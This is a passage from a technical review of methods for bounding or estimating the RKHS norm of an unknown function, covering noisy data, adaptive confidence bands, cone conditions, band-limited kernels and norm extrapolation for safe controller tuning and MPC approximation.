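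Finite data also cannot refute the assumption that f belongs to the RKHS. Wenzel and colleagues note that a function belongs to the RKHS if and only if the norms of its interpolants stay below some fixed number for all data sets. They consider unbounded growth easy to detect. A long run of rising norms is good reason to suspect that f lies outside the RKHS, but a function in the RKHS with a larger norm than expected could produce the same pattern.

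### What noise does to the test

The lower bound requires exact values of f. With noisy values, the interpolant also fits the noise, and its norm can exceed that of f. Suppose an experimenter measures f(x) = x at 0.5 and 0.501, with errors of +0.1 and −0.1. The interpolant must fall by about 0.2 over a distance of 0.001, which gives it a norm of 4.48. Someone who used 4.48 as a lower bound would reject the correct norm, 1.5275.

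If every error is at most ε, Maddalena and colleagues show how to correct for the errors by calculating the most they could have added to the interpolant's squared norm and subtracting it. The result is the m² in the closed-form limits, where m is the smallest norm of any function that fits the readings to within ε. The data rule out B only if B is less than m.

This corrected test is safe but refutes fewer bounds. Suppose the readings at −1, 0 and 1 are still −1, 0 and 1, but each could be off by 0.1. Then m is 1.369, and the data no longer refute B = 1.5. More readings may not help much. The function 0.9x stays within 0.1 of x on the whole interval and has a norm of only 1.375, so even infinitely many readings that matched x exactly would not refute B = 1.4. When the noise has no fixed limit, as with normally distributed errors, the data can refute a bound only at some chosen confidence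 level.

### The same obstacle in statistics

Statisticians encountered a version of this problem when seeking confidence bands that adapt to the smoothness of an unknown function. They usually measure smoothness by a Hölder condition. For an exponent s between 0 and 1, the condition is that |f(x) − f(y)| is at most M·|x − y|ˢ, and for larger s a similar condition applies to the derivatives. A larger s means a smoother function, and M corresponds to the RKHS norm bound B.

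*On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) studies confidence bands for an unknown probability density on [0, 1], based on n independent draws. A band is honest if, from some sample size onwards, it contains the density with at least the promised probability for every density in the class at once. If the density's smoothness s is known, the width of the best honest band shrinks in proportion to (log n/n) to the power s/(2s + 1). For a million draws, leaving constants aside, this is about 0.011 if s = 2 and 0.061 if s = ½. An adaptive band would be narrow when the density is smooth and wide when it is rough, without the user specifying the smoothness.

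No honest band can do this for all densities in the rougher class. Low proved this theorem in 1997. Hoffmann and Nickl restate it and prove a sharper version, using small bumps much as the argument above uses spikes. Their proof starts with the uniform density and creates many alternatives, each by adding one small bump in a different place. An honest band has to contain each alternative whenever that alternative is the truth. If the band were also narrow whenever the truth is uniform, a statistician could detect a bump by checking whether the band contains any of the alternatives. But for small enough bumps, no test does appreciably better than guessing, so the band cannot be that narrow. Because the data are random, a bump can go undetected even where there are data points, as long as it is too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

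The theorem is surprising because estimators can adapt to an unknown s. Several standard methods estimate the density about as accurately when s is unknown as when it is known. A statistician can therefore get a good estimate without being able to tell from the data how good it is.

Hoffmann and Nickl recover a positive result for two classes of densities, one smooth and one rough, by excluding rough densities too close to the smooth class. An honest adaptive band exists if and only if the excluded margin is at least of the order of the rough class's band width. The margin shrinks as n grows, so any particular density in the original classes is eventually allowed, and the band is eventually valid for it. The exclusion still matters for a finite sample. The sample size at which the band becomes valid depends on the unknown density, so nobody knows whether a given sample is large enough.

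All of this assumes that M is known. Hoffmann and Nickl show that when M is unknown, the width of an honest band has to grow with M, even if s is given. They note that M cannot be reliably estimated over the full class without additional assumptions.

### Functions that look alike at every scale

One such assumption is self-similarity, which means roughly that a function is as irregular at fine scales as it appears at coarse ones. Giné and Nickl used a condition of this kind in 2010, still assuming that M was known. They approximated f at finer and finer resolutions and required the error at each resolution to be at least a fixed fraction of the largest error the Hölder condition allows.

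Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, weakened the condition and removed the need for M. Bull splits f into wavelets, which are short wiggles at different places and scales. Those at level j are about 2⁻ʲ wide. After a rescaling that depends on s, the Hölder norm is simply the size of the largest wavelet coefficient, so M is a limit on all of them. A function is self-similar if, for every starting level j, at least one rescaled coefficient between levels j and ρj has a size of at least εM. Here ε is a fraction between 0 and 1, and ρ is a whole number that sets how wide a range of scales one has to search. (For the smoothest class that the method covers, only the coarsest range has to comply.)

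If s is known, dividing the largest rescaled coefficient in the coarsest range by ε gives an upper bound on M. With ε = 0.1, for instance, no finer coefficient can be more than ten times as large, after rescaling, as the largest one in that range. Bull's method also estimates s, by comparing a coarse range with a fine one, and allows for noise. The resulting bands are honest for every M at once, though, like the other results in this literature, the guarantee is for large samples.

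The condition rules out functions that look smooth at observable scales but are rough at smaller ones. The straight line with a spike is such a function, unless ε is very small or the coarsest range already reaches the spike's scale.

Bull defends ruling out these functions by arguing that self-similar functions are typical. If one draws all the rescaled wavelet coefficients independently and uniformly between −M and M, the resulting function is self-similar with probability 1, for some ε and ρ. But this draw typically makes the rescaled coefficients similar in size at every scale, so it more or less assumes self-similarity. It poorly describes the performance of a controller that works well except in one narrow range of gains, where it excites a resonance. The result also doesn't determine which ε and ρ to use. Bull suggests choosing them by domain knowledge or by convention, as with the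 95% confidence level, and leaves open whether that would be good enough in practice.

This type of condition cannot be weakened much. Bull proves that if the range of scales may grow without limit, so that calm stretches become longer and longer, no band can adapt to a continuous range of smoothness. This holds even when M is known, and even for bands that only have to be valid eventually.

### Cones in place of balls

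Clancy and colleagues found a different condition for numerical analysis, where the values are exact and the goal is to compute an integral or approximate a function to a given accuracy. Guaranteed algorithms in that field traditionally assume that f lies in a ball, meaning that some measure of its roughness is at most a known number, as in ‖f‖ ≤ B. Clancy and colleagues instead assume that f lies in a cone, meaning that a strong measure of roughness is at most τ times a weaker one.

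For approximating a function on [0, 1], the strong measure is the largest curvature, max|f″|. The weaker one, D, is the largest difference between the slope of f and its average slope over the interval. The cone condition is

max|f″| ≤ τ·D.

D is easier to estimate than the curvature. Take n evenly spaced values, join them with straight lines, and let Dₙ be the largest difference between the slope of any segment and the average slope. Clancy and colleagues show that Dₙ never exceeds D and falls short of it by at most max|f″|/(2n − 2). Under the cone condition the shortfall is at most τD/(2n − 2), and solving for D gives

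max|f″| ≤ τ·D ≤ τ·Dₙ/(1 − τ/(2n − 2)),

provided n is greater than 1 + τ/2. Everything on the right is computable, so finite data now bound the roughness from above.

For f(x) = sin(2πx), 21 values give Dₙ = 6.18. With τ = 10, max|f″| is then at most 82.4, about twice its true value of 39.5. The straight-line approximation is off by at most max|f″|/(8(n − 1)²), which is at most 0.026 here.

The cone rules out narrow spikes. Clancy and colleagues describe 1/τ as a length scale for the spikes that the algorithm can handle. They use a related cone for integrals, with the total variation of the slope as the strong measure. For the straight line with its spike, rescaled from [−1, 1] to unit length, the strong measure is 400 times the weak one. A user who chooses τ below 400 therefore excludes this spike by assumption. If τ is 400 or more, the user has to take at least 202 evenly spaced values,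 which are close enough together that some must land on the spike.

Another advantage of a cone over a ball is that τ, unlike a norm bound, does not depend on the units or overall size of f, because doubling f doubles both sides of the condition. An engineer who knows nothing about the size of f may still have an opinion about how narrow its features could be.

Finite data can still refute a value of τ but cannot confirm one. The second differences of the data give a lower bound on the curvature. In the sine example this bound is 39.2, which shows that τ must be at least 5.47. The true ratio is 6.28, so a value such as 5.5 would be too small, but the data would not refute it. When the data do refute τ, Clancy and colleagues recommend raising it to twice the smallest value consistent with the data.

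In a test on 10,000 random bumps whose widths varied by a factor of 1,000, the integration algorithm returned a wrong answer without warning for 75% of them when τ started at 10, and for 12% when it started at 1,000. Three standard MATLAB tools failed on 71% to 92%. The bumps were chosen to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on everyday integrals. As guaranteed, the new algorithm succeeded on every function inside the final cone unless it had warned that it was running out of its allotted sample points, so its silent failures were all on functions outside the cone.

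Neither condition transfers easily to safe exploration. Both the cone algorithm and Bull's method need observations from the whole interval, and the cone algorithm needs them evenly spaced. An engineer who could safely measure anywhere in the interval could use either method, or the extrapolation method of Wenzel and colleagues, which adds a smoothness condition. In a safe search, the engineer may measure only where a certificate already permits it, and a spike in the unexplored part of the interval would not show up in those measurements.

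## Can the norm be calculated from known properties of the function?

Finite data can't bound the norm from above without a further assumption, but engineers usually know something about a machine before they measure anything, such as the range its safety score may have or how quickly the score can change when someone turns the dial. If such facts determined B, engineers could calculate it instead of guessing.

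Fiedler and colleagues went through the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that can be used to calculate it from known properties of the function. To their knowledge, nobody can currently derive a numerical upper bound from realistic assumptions, except in trivial cases. They are right about most kernels, but there is a useful exception.

### The known formulas

For any kernel, the norm of f is the supremum of the norms of its minimum-norm interpolants over all finite sets of exact data. Using this formula requires knowing f everywhere, which is what the experiment is meant to find out.

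For a continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set, f is a sum of fixed basis functions with coefficients c₁, c₂, …, and

‖f‖² = Σⱼ cⱼ²/λⱼ.

The kernel determines the numbers λⱼ, which shrink towards zero. A tiny coefficient late in the sequence can therefore dominate the sum, so bounding the norm requires a limit on every coefficient.

If the kernel depends only on the difference x − z, there is also a formula in terms of frequencies. For functions on the whole real line,

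‖f‖² = (1/2π)·∫ |f̂(ω)|²/k̂(ω) dω,

where f̂ and k̂ are the Fourier transforms of f and of the kernel. Since k̂ falls towards zero at high frequencies, the norm penalises fast oscillations heavily, and a bound requires a limit on all of them.

Finally, the norm of some kernels is equal or comparable to a Sobolev norm, which adds up the integrals of the squares of f and its derivatives. The formula for the running example is of this type.

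Fiedler and colleagues value these formulas for the intuition they give, and suggest that nobody has used them to obtain norm bounds because, for many other kernel methods, the theory requires only that f belongs to the RKHS and the algorithm never uses its norm.

### Height and slope are enough for one kernel

For the running example's kernel, the calculation takes one line. Suppose |f| is at most M and |f′| is at most L on the interval [a, b]. Putting these limits into the norm formula gives

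‖f‖² ≤ M² + ½(b − a)(ℓL² + M²/ℓ).

With M = 1, L = 5, ℓ = 0.2 and an interval of length 1, the right side is 6, so B = 2.45 is valid. No smaller bound can be derived from M and L alone, because a function that stays close to M while zigzagging in tiny steps with slopes of ±L can come arbitrarily close to this bound.

For f(x) = x on [−1, 1] with ℓ = 1, the limits M = 1 and L = 1 give B = √3 ≈ 1.73, about 13% above the true norm of 1.5275. After one exact measurement at 0.5, this B certifies the settings within 0.182 on either side, which is enough for the search to continue. The true norm would certify those within 0.241.

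SafeOpt already requires L from its user, so with this kernel the only new quantity is M. L and one exact measurement also give a value for M, though a poor one. If f(0.5) = 0.5 and L = 1, the score cannot exceed 2 in size anywhere on [−1, 1]. But M = 2 leads to B = 3, which permitted almost no exploration in the earlier example, so a separate limit on the score's size is worth having. An engineer who trusts L could also certify settings directly from L, without using B.

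Random samples may not improve on this simple calculation. *Non-asymptotic confidence regions on RKHS* (Gamboa and Roustant, 2025) studies a norm similar to the running example's, with the integral of f² + f′² over [0, 1] as its square. If someone can measure both f and f′ at random settings, the average of f² + f′² estimates the squared norm. With ten such settings, the paper's nominal 75% upper bound held in all 200 repetitions of one experiment. But the method needs a known upper limit on f² + f′², and that limit is already a valid B².

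When f′ is not measured, one method uses an expansion of f in cosines, √2·cos(πjx), with coefficients cⱼ. The squared norm is then Σ(1 + π²j²)cⱼ². The first few terms are estimated from samples, and the share of the norm contributed by the remaining terms is assumed to be below some limit. With only this assumption, the method needs more than 4,000 samples. It needs fewer if the coefficients are also assumed to shrink quickly. In the worked example, |cⱼ| is assumed to be at most 0.682/j⁵, which implies that |f| is at most 1 and |f′| is at most 3.28.

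The table compares upper bounds on the norm in this example, where the true norm is about 1.56. The ranges cover two assumptions about the omitted terms.

| Basis of the bound | Upper bound on the norm |
|---|---|
| 10 samples | 7.27–7.57 |
| 100 samples | 3.14–3.66 |
| 1,000 samples | 1.91–2.22 |
| Limits on height and slope, no samples | 3.43 |
| Limits on the coefficients, no samples | 2.25 |

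Gamboa and Roustant point out that the limits on height and slope give a smaller bound than ten samples do, and in one of the two cases a smaller bound than a hundred. The bound in the last row, which comes from putting the assumed limits on cⱼ into the series, is smaller still, and 1,000 samples barely improve on it in the less favourable case. The sampling bounds also look slightly better than they should, because the user picks the number of cosines that gives the smallest result, which reduces the confidence somewhat below the nominal 90%.

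The series formula can produce a number for the norm if someone knows how fast the coefficients shrink. But a limit on slope is much easier to relate to a machine than a limit of 0.682/j⁵ on the cosine coefficients.

### More than one dial

The calculation from M and L works because the running example has a single input and a rough kernel. For an RKHS that matches a Sobolev space in d dimensions, the order of smoothness must be greater than d/2, so first derivatives are enough in one dimension but not in two. Wenzel and colleagues state the same d/2 condition for their method.

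On a line, the narrower a spike of a given height is, the more it adds to a norm built from f and its first derivative. On a plane, a cone of height 1 and radius w has slope 1/w over an area of πw², so its integral of squared slope is π however narrow it is. A spike of the same height with gentler outer slopes can bring this integral as close to zero as one likes. On a plane, a norm built from f and its first derivatives would therefore place no limit on f at an unmeasured setting, so no kernel can generate such a norm.

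The cart-pole controller has four gains, and tuning all of them requires an order above 2, so the smallest whole-number order is 3. The engineer would have to bound the score and 34 partial derivatives, 20 of them third-order. Experience with a machine seems unlikely to justify a number for the third derivative of its score with respect to three different gains.

Even these limits would not be enough, because the norm of most such kernels is only equivalent to the Sobolev norm. The RKHS norm is then at most some constant C times the Sobolev norm, and calculating B requires a value for C. The constant depends on the kernel, the length scale and the shape of the region, and theorems often prove that it exists without giving its value. It need not be close to 1. Under the running example's kernel with ℓ = 0.01, the constant function 1 on [−1, 1] has a squared RKHS norm of 101, while its squared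 Sobolev norm, the integral of f² + f′², is 2.

Multiplying copies of the running example's kernel, one for each dial, avoids the unknown constant and gives the norm an exact formula again. But with two dials, the formula contains the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, which measures how much turning one dial changes the effect of the other. With four dials, it contains a fourth-order mixed derivative.

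### The squared-exponential kernel

With the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−|x − z|²/γ²), even one dial is too many. Expanding the frequency formula as a power series gives

‖f‖² = (1/(γ√π))·Σₙ ((γ²/4)ⁿ/n!)·∫ f⁽ⁿ⁾(x)² dx,

where f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative, n runs from 0 to infinity and the integrals cover the whole real line. Every derivative appears, so limits on the first few say nothing about the rest of the sum.

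For example, with γ = 1, the ripple 0.001·exp(−x²)·cos(8x) has a norm of about 6,300, even though it is never higher than 0.001 or steeper than 0.009. Replacing the 8 with a 2 reduces the norm to 0.002. Under the running example's kernel with ℓ = 1, the calculation from height and slope gives a norm below 0.01 for the cos(8x) ripple on [−1, 1].

Restricting a function to an interval does not change its norm, because functions in this RKHS are so smooth that their values on any interval, however short, determine them everywhere. For example, the constant 1 on [−1, 1] has only one extension this smooth, the constant 1 on the whole line. The square of that extension has an infinite integral, so the constant function has no finite norm. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel proved in 2006 that the space contains no constants other than zero, and Minh showed in 2010 that it contains no other polynomials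 either. The straight line f(x) = x, used as the safety score throughout, therefore has no valid B under this kernel.

The RKHS of a Gaussian kernel does not contain the constant function 1, but it does contain close approximations with very different norms. With γ = 1, exp(−x²/100) stays within 0.01 of 1 on [−1, 1] and has a norm of 2.66, while exp(−x²/10000) stays within 0.0001 and has a norm of 8.41. An engineer could not tell from any realistic experiment which of these functions describes the machine, or whether the true function is the constant, for which no B is large enough. Adding a constant to the kernel brings constant functions into the space, but not sloping lines.

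The length scale matters just as much. Fiedler and colleagues warn that f can lie outside the space even if it belongs to the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel with a different length scale. For example, with γ = 1 the bump exp(−x²/0.8²) has a norm of 1.10, but the slightly narrower bump exp(−x²/0.7²) has no finite norm. Wenzel and colleagues leave the kernel out of their estimation method, partly because they consider its RKHS "rather small".

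### Functions with a highest frequency

The physical assumption that f contains no frequency above η limits all its derivatives at once, because each differentiation multiplies the integral of the square by at most η². For the squared-exponential kernel, the series for the squared norm is then at most exp(γ²η²/4)/(γ√π) times the integral of f². If that integral is 1 and η = 30, taking the square root gives B = 7.3 for γ = 0.1. For γ = 1, the exponent is 225, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

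A different kernel gets rid of the exponential. The functions on the real line with no frequency above η and a finite integral of f² form a Paley–Wiener space, whose kernel is sin(η(x − z))/(π(x − z)). Its RKHS norm is simply the ordinary L2 norm, so

‖f‖² = ∫ f(x)² dx.

No derivatives are left, and random samples can estimate an integral of f².

Csáji and Horváth (2022), in *Nonparametric, Nonasymptotic Confidence Bands with Paley-Wiener Kernels for Band-Limited Functions*, turn this into a norm bound. For exact measurements, they assume that:

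- f has no frequency above a known η
- the inputs are independent random draws, spread uniformly over [0, 1]
- |f| is at most 1 on [0, 1]
- the integral of f² outside [0, 1] is at most a known number, δ₀

With probability at least 1 − α, the squared norm is then at most

κ = (1/n)·Σ yᵢ² + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) + δ₀.

The first term estimates the integral of f² over [0, 1]. The second allows for that estimate being too low, using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values is likely to fall below its mean. The last accounts for f outside [0, 1], where there are no samples. Replacing B² with κ in the exact-data formula gives a band that contains f on all of [0, 1] with the same probability.

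The spikes that defeated other attempts are not a problem here, because a spike much narrower than 1/η would need frequencies above η. But f could still be large outside [0, 1] without affecting any sample. Csáji and Horváth need δ₀ because they cannot assume that f is zero there, since the zero function is the only band-limited function that vanishes outside an interval.

These assumptions imply a norm bound even without samples. If |f| is at most 1 on [0, 1], then ‖f‖² is at most 1 + δ₀. The only use of samples is to tighten this bound. With n = 10 and α = 0.1, the allowance for sampling error is 0.34, so if the sampled values of f² average 0.1, the bound on ‖f‖² is 0.44 + δ₀.

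With noisy measurements, Csáji and Horváth first find intervals that contain the true values of f at d of the inputs, where d is typically about √n. They assume that the noise is symmetric around zero, so randomly flipping the signs of the errors produces equally likely data. The method rejects a list of candidate values if the errors they imply stand out from the sign-flipped versions. The norm bound then uses the largest squared value in each interval, with d in place of n. If the intervals fail with probability at most β, the final band holds with probability at least 1 − α − β.

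Their experiments use η = 30 and random functions made of 20 bumps. They show usable bands from 10 exact measurements, and from 100 noisy ones with d = 20, but do not count how often the bands hold. Gamboa and Roustant did count in a similar test with ten exact measurements. The 75% norm bound held in about 98% of 200 samples and the 50% bound in about 86%. The resulting band contained the whole function almost every time, even at the 50% level. They calculated the height limit and δ₀ from the known test function, which a user could not do. (If the height limit is C instead of 1, the Hoeffding term should be multiplied by C². Gamboa and Roustant print C, which makes the bound too small when C is above 1.)

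Gamboa and Roustant also mistakenly call the band of Csáji and Horváth too optimistic because it considers only interpolants, and so only a finite-dimensional part of the space. If a permitted function takes some value at x, a permitted interpolant takes the same value there, so considering only interpolants does not make the band narrower. Scharnhorst and colleagues could compute their sharpest limits from finitely many kernel functions for the same reason.

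### Later versions and what they assume

*Improving Kernel-Based Nonasymptotic Simultaneous Confidence Bands* (Csáji and Horváth, 2024) drops the requirement of symmetric noise. Its method shuffles the errors instead of flipping their signs, which works if the errors are independent and identically distributed. It also bounds the true values jointly instead of one at a time, which tightens the norm bound. *Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Band-Limited Functions by Improved Norm Bounds* (Csáji and Horváth, 2025) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a randomised version for small samples and a version that uses the observed variance for larger ones.

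The newest version, in *MiNCE* (Csáji and Horváth, 2026), allows several inputs and no longer needs δ₀. The inputs can follow any known density h that is positive everywhere, and the method averages yᵢ²/h(xᵢ) instead of yᵢ² to compensate for regions that are rarely sampled. In exchange, it requires a known number ϱ such that f(x)² ≤ ϱ·h(x) for every x. Integrating both sides gives ‖f‖² ≤ ϱ, so here too the user supplies a norm bound at the start. The condition also rules out normally distributed inputs, because a band-limited function cannot decay as fast as a normal density. The experiments use a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

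Csáji and Horváth prove that the band shrinks to f everywhere as the sample grows. With exact measurements of a function with a maximum height of 1, the average worst-case error of their 90% intervals fell from 0.74 with 25 samples to 0.11 with 100 and 0.02 with 400.

With noise, the bound depends heavily on ϱ, the cap that Csáji and Horváth put on every term. They use a cap because an input far out in the tail has a tiny density, and dividing even a small uncertainty by it produces a huge term. As the sample grew from 100 to 500, the median bound on the squared norm fell from 4.79 to 2.92 with the cap but rose from 13 to 51 without it.

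The highest frequency η is easiest to justify when x is time and f is a signal that has passed through a filter with a known cutoff. A controller's score as a function of its gain has not been filtered this way, and it may change abruptly where the controller becomes unstable. Choosing a cautiously high η does limited harm. A function with no frequency above 30 also has none above 60, and its norm is the same in both spaces, so doubling η widens the band but leaves B unchanged.

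The random inputs are a bigger obstacle for safe exploration because they have to come from the whole region. Like Bull's method and the cone algorithm, this method therefore suits problems in which every measurement is harmless, such as reading a sensor at random times.

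## Can the norm be extrapolated from noise-free samples?

Sometimes an engineer can measure the unknown function exactly, anywhere and without risk, for instance when f is the output of a slow computer program. If f belongs to the RKHS, the interpolant's norm is a lower bound on ‖f‖ and approaches it as the samples fill the region. For f(x) = x on [−1, 1] with ℓ = 1, evenly spaced grids of 3, 5 and 9 points that include both ends give norms of 1.5209, 1.5254 and 1.5270, while the true norm is 1.5275. Extrapolation methods fit a curve to such a sequence and use the curve's limit as B.

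### Watching for a plateau

Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems*, used the idea without a formula. They needed a norm bound to learn the unmodelled part of a machine's dynamics from data, and obtained one by manually checking whether the interpolant's norm had converged. They illustrated the complete control method with a numerical simulation. Wenzel and colleagues credit them with the idea, although Scharnhorst and colleagues had already described the same plateau in the appendix where they recommend a safety factor. Both versions assume that a norm that has stopped rising will not start rising again.

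A related shortcut uses the interpolant's norm directly in the error formula. Karvonen (2022), in *Error Bounds and the Asymptotic Setting in Kernel-Based Approximation*, multiplies the worst-case error for functions of norm 1 by an estimate of the kernel's scale. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of that scale is ‖s‖/√n, which for the nine samples above is 0.51, a third of the true norm. Karvonen proposes using the resulting error bounds to decide when to stop sampling. This use is less demanding than certifying safety, because stopping too early only makes the approximation somewhat less accurate.

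### Control laws computed in advance

*Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023) replaced the manual check with a formula. Its application is model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, MPC solves an optimization problem to plan a machine's inputs based on its predicted behaviour, then applies the first input of the best plan. This can be too slow. For a medical plasma device in the paper's tests, one solution took 507 milliseconds, but the controller had to supply a new input every 500 milliseconds.

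In this setting f is the control law, the map from the machine's state to the input that MPC computes. An engineer can solve the optimization problem for many states in advance, interpolate the resulting inputs, and run the fast interpolant on the machine. If the interpolant is within a tolerance ε of f at every state, and the original controller was designed to withstand input errors of that size, the machine still stays within its limits. Showing that the interpolant is within ε of f between the samples requires a bound on ‖f‖.

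Their algorithm, ALKIA-X, starts with a coarse grid of 2ᵖ + 1 points per side and a finer one of 2ᵖ⁺¹ + 1. In the experiments p = 2, so the grids have 5 and 9 points per side. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the norms of the two interpolants, the algorithm takes

B = γ₁·(γ₂/γ₁)^λ, with λ = 2 + 2⁻ᵖ.

This is the limit of an exponential curve through the two norms, after the algorithm adds a small amount proportional to ε to each. The curve has two free parameters, so it fits any two values exactly, and the fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape.

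On fine grids, the formula in effect assumes that each halving of the spacing halves the gap between the norm computed from the samples and the true norm. If the gap shrinks by more than half, B is too high, which is safe. For the straight line it shrinks by about three quarters, and the formula gives 1.5289, slightly above the true 1.5275. If the gap shrinks by less than half, B is too low. This happens with f(x) = tanh(50x), a control law that switches steeply from −1 to 1 around zero. The 5-point and 9-point grids give norms of 1.91 and 2.41, and the formula extrapolates these to 3.23, but the true norm under the same kernel is 5.94.

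ALKIA-X has some protection against this kind of error. If the tolerance requires a finer grid than a preset limit allows, the algorithm splits the region into smaller cubes, shortens the length scale and extrapolates again in each cube. Steep areas therefore tend to get more samples. But the error guarantee still depends on the explicit assumption that every extrapolated limit is at least the true norm in its cube. Tokmak and colleagues call the extrapolation a heuristic and write that the assumption "may fail on some occasions", although in their abstract they promise "guaranteed satisfaction" of any error bound.

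In a test on a simulated chemical reactor with two states and a tolerance of 0.0051, ALKIA-X split the region into 1,996 cubes and took 1.56 million samples in about ten hours. On a grid of 90,000 states, the largest error was 0.00246, about half the tolerance. This is good evidence that the interpolant is generally accurate, but weak evidence about the norm. There were about 17 samples for every test state, so the test would probably also miss any feature narrow enough to fall between the samples.

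For the plasma device, which has three states, they capped the memory instead of setting a tolerance. The interpolant took 96 microseconds to compute each input, and in a simulated treatment its inputs stayed within 0.003 of the original controller's.

### Why the missing norm shrinks at a definite rate

Tokmak and colleagues chose an exponential curve because it resembled what they saw. Wenzel and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ALKIA-X, instead derive the curve's shape from a theorem.

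The fill distance h in the theorem measures how densely the samples cover the region. It is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample. On an evenly spaced grid that includes both ends of an interval, h is half the gap between neighbouring samples.

It also needs a scale of smoothness. Recall that the squared RKHS norm is Σⱼ cⱼ²/λⱼ, where the cⱼ are the coefficients of f in the kernel's own basis functions and the λⱼ shrink towards zero. The power space of order ϑ contains the functions for which

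Σⱼ cⱼ²/λⱼ^ϑ

is finite. At ϑ = 1 this is the RKHS itself. A larger ϑ divides by smaller numbers, so the coefficients have to shrink faster and f has to be smoother.

Wenzel and colleagues consider kernels whose RKHS matches a Sobolev space of order τ. For the running example τ = 1. The theorem states that, for ϑ between 1 and 2, f belongs to every power space of order below ϑ if and only if, for every ϑ′ < ϑ, there is a constant C such that

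‖f − s‖ ≤ C·h^((ϑ′ − 1)τ)

for all sets of samples.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Samples with fill distance h can pin down the slowly varying basis functions but not those that oscillate on scales shorter than h. For these kernels, the unresolved functions are the ones with λⱼ below about h^(2τ). Their share of the squared norm is

Σ cⱼ²/λⱼ = Σ (cⱼ²/λⱼ^ϑ)·λⱼ^(ϑ − 1),

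which is at most about h^(2τ(ϑ − 1)) times the power-space sum. Taking the square root gives the rate in the theorem. If f is in the RKHS but has no smoothness to spare, ϑ = 1 and the exponent is zero. The missing norm still goes to zero, but it may do so as slowly as it likes, and there is no rate to extrapolate.

Mathematicians call this faster convergence superconvergence. *Superconvergence of Kernel-Based Interpolation* (2016) uses the term for cases in which f is smoother than the functions that approximate it and this extra smoothness sets the rate. The theorem's step from smoothness to rate comes from *General superconvergence for kernel-based approximation* (Karvonen, Santin and Wenzel, 2025). The opposite step, from an observed rate to smoothness, requires a result called an inverse statement. *Sharp inverse statements for kernel approximation* (2026) treats such results for a family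 of kernels that includes the Matérn and Wendland kernels.

Extra smoothness inside the region is not always enough, because superconvergence also depends critically on boundary conditions, as Karvonen and colleagues stress. For the straight line, the missing squared norm shrinks in proportion to h² if the grid includes both ends of [−1, 1], but only in proportion to h if the last samples sit a distance h inside the ends. In the second case, the interpolant decays towards zero beyond the last sample while the line keeps rising, and this mismatch accounts for most of the missing squared norm. The mismatch disappears only for functions whose slope at each end matches the decay of the kernel.

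The boundary conditions usually take effect only above some order greater than 1. Wenzel and colleagues therefore expect the missing norm of a smooth function to shrink at least as fast as √h, even if the function satisfies none of these conditions.

### Two ways to use the rate

The first algorithm fits a curve to the squared norms of the interpolants. Since ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖², where s is the interpolant, ‖s‖² should approach its limit roughly like c₁ − c₁′h^β.

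1. Choose several sets of evenly spread samples with decreasing fill distances.
2. For each set, compute h and the interpolant's squared norm.
3. Find the values of c₁, c₁′ and β that fit these pairs best by least squares.
4. Report √c₁ as the estimate of ‖f‖.

The user does not need to know ϑ, because the data determine β. For the straight line, the squared norms on the 3-, 5- and 9-point grids are 2.3130, 2.3269 and 2.3316. The fit gives β = 1.55 and a norm estimate of 1.5278, which is 0.02% too high. Unlike the two-grid formula, the fit can also reveal that the grids are too coarse. For the steep tanh curve, the squared norms are 2.31, 3.65 and 5.83. The increases grow from 1.34 to 2.18, so no curve of this form that levels off can fit these values.

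The second algorithm aims for an upper bound. It uses nested grids, each of which contains all the points of the one before. If s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the interpolants, the successive changes are at right angles to one another, so

‖f‖² = ‖s₀‖² + ‖s₁ − s₀‖² + ‖s₂ − s₁‖² + …

Both sⱼ and sⱼ₊₁ are close to f, so by the triangle inequality and the theorem their difference has norm at most 2C·hⱼᵇ, where b = (ϑ′ − 1)τ. If each fill distance is ρ times the last, the squares of these limits form a geometric series, and its sum gives

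‖f‖² ≤ ‖s₀‖² + 4C²h₀²ᵇ/(1 − ρ²ᵇ).

This inequality is rigorous, but it contains C and b, which the algorithm estimates by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each change against the logarithm of h. The slope estimates b, and the intercept estimates log(2C).

In the proof, 2C·hᵇ lies above every change, including those on untested grids. The fitted line has no such safety margin because it runs through the middle of the observed changes. The formula therefore gives an estimate of ‖f‖² rather than an upper bound, adding up the remaining changes on the assumption that the trend continues. For the straight line on the three grids above, the second algorithm returns exactly the same number as the first, 1.5278. With more grids the two can differ because they weight the data differently.

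### Accuracy on functions with known norms

Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on six functions of one variable, with up to 513 samples, and three functions of two variables, with up to 81² = 6,561. They used three Matérn kernels. Matérn 0 is the running example's kernel, and Matérn 1 and Matérn 2 generate progressively smoother functions. The table gives some of the results in one dimension, where they could calculate the true norms.

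| Function on [−1, 1] | Kernel | First algorithm | Second algorithm | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | Matérn 0 | 1.52753 | 1.52757 | 1.52752 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 0 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 1 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 21.19207 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 2 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 | 64.68946 |
| (x² − 1)² | Matérn 2 | 7.30864 | 7.31385 | 7.30122 |

Across all 16 cases with a known finite norm, the first algorithm's estimates were within about 0.1% of the true norm and the second's within about 0.6%. Both are much more accurate than guesses, which may be wrong by a factor of two or more. For the functions of two variables, there was no true norm to compare with, and the two algorithms differed by up to about 3%.

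The fitted exponents also agree with the theory. For |x|, β was 0.999, the value expected when the ends of the interval determine the rate. For (x² − 1)² under Matérn 0, β was 2.129. This function satisfies the boundary conditions because it and its slope are both zero at ±1.

The first algorithm's estimate fell below the true norm in three of the 16 cases. The second algorithm's estimate was also too low for sin(2πx) under Matérn 0, at 4.49873 against a true norm of 4.49880. Wenzel and colleagues report both numbers in their table, but write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound.

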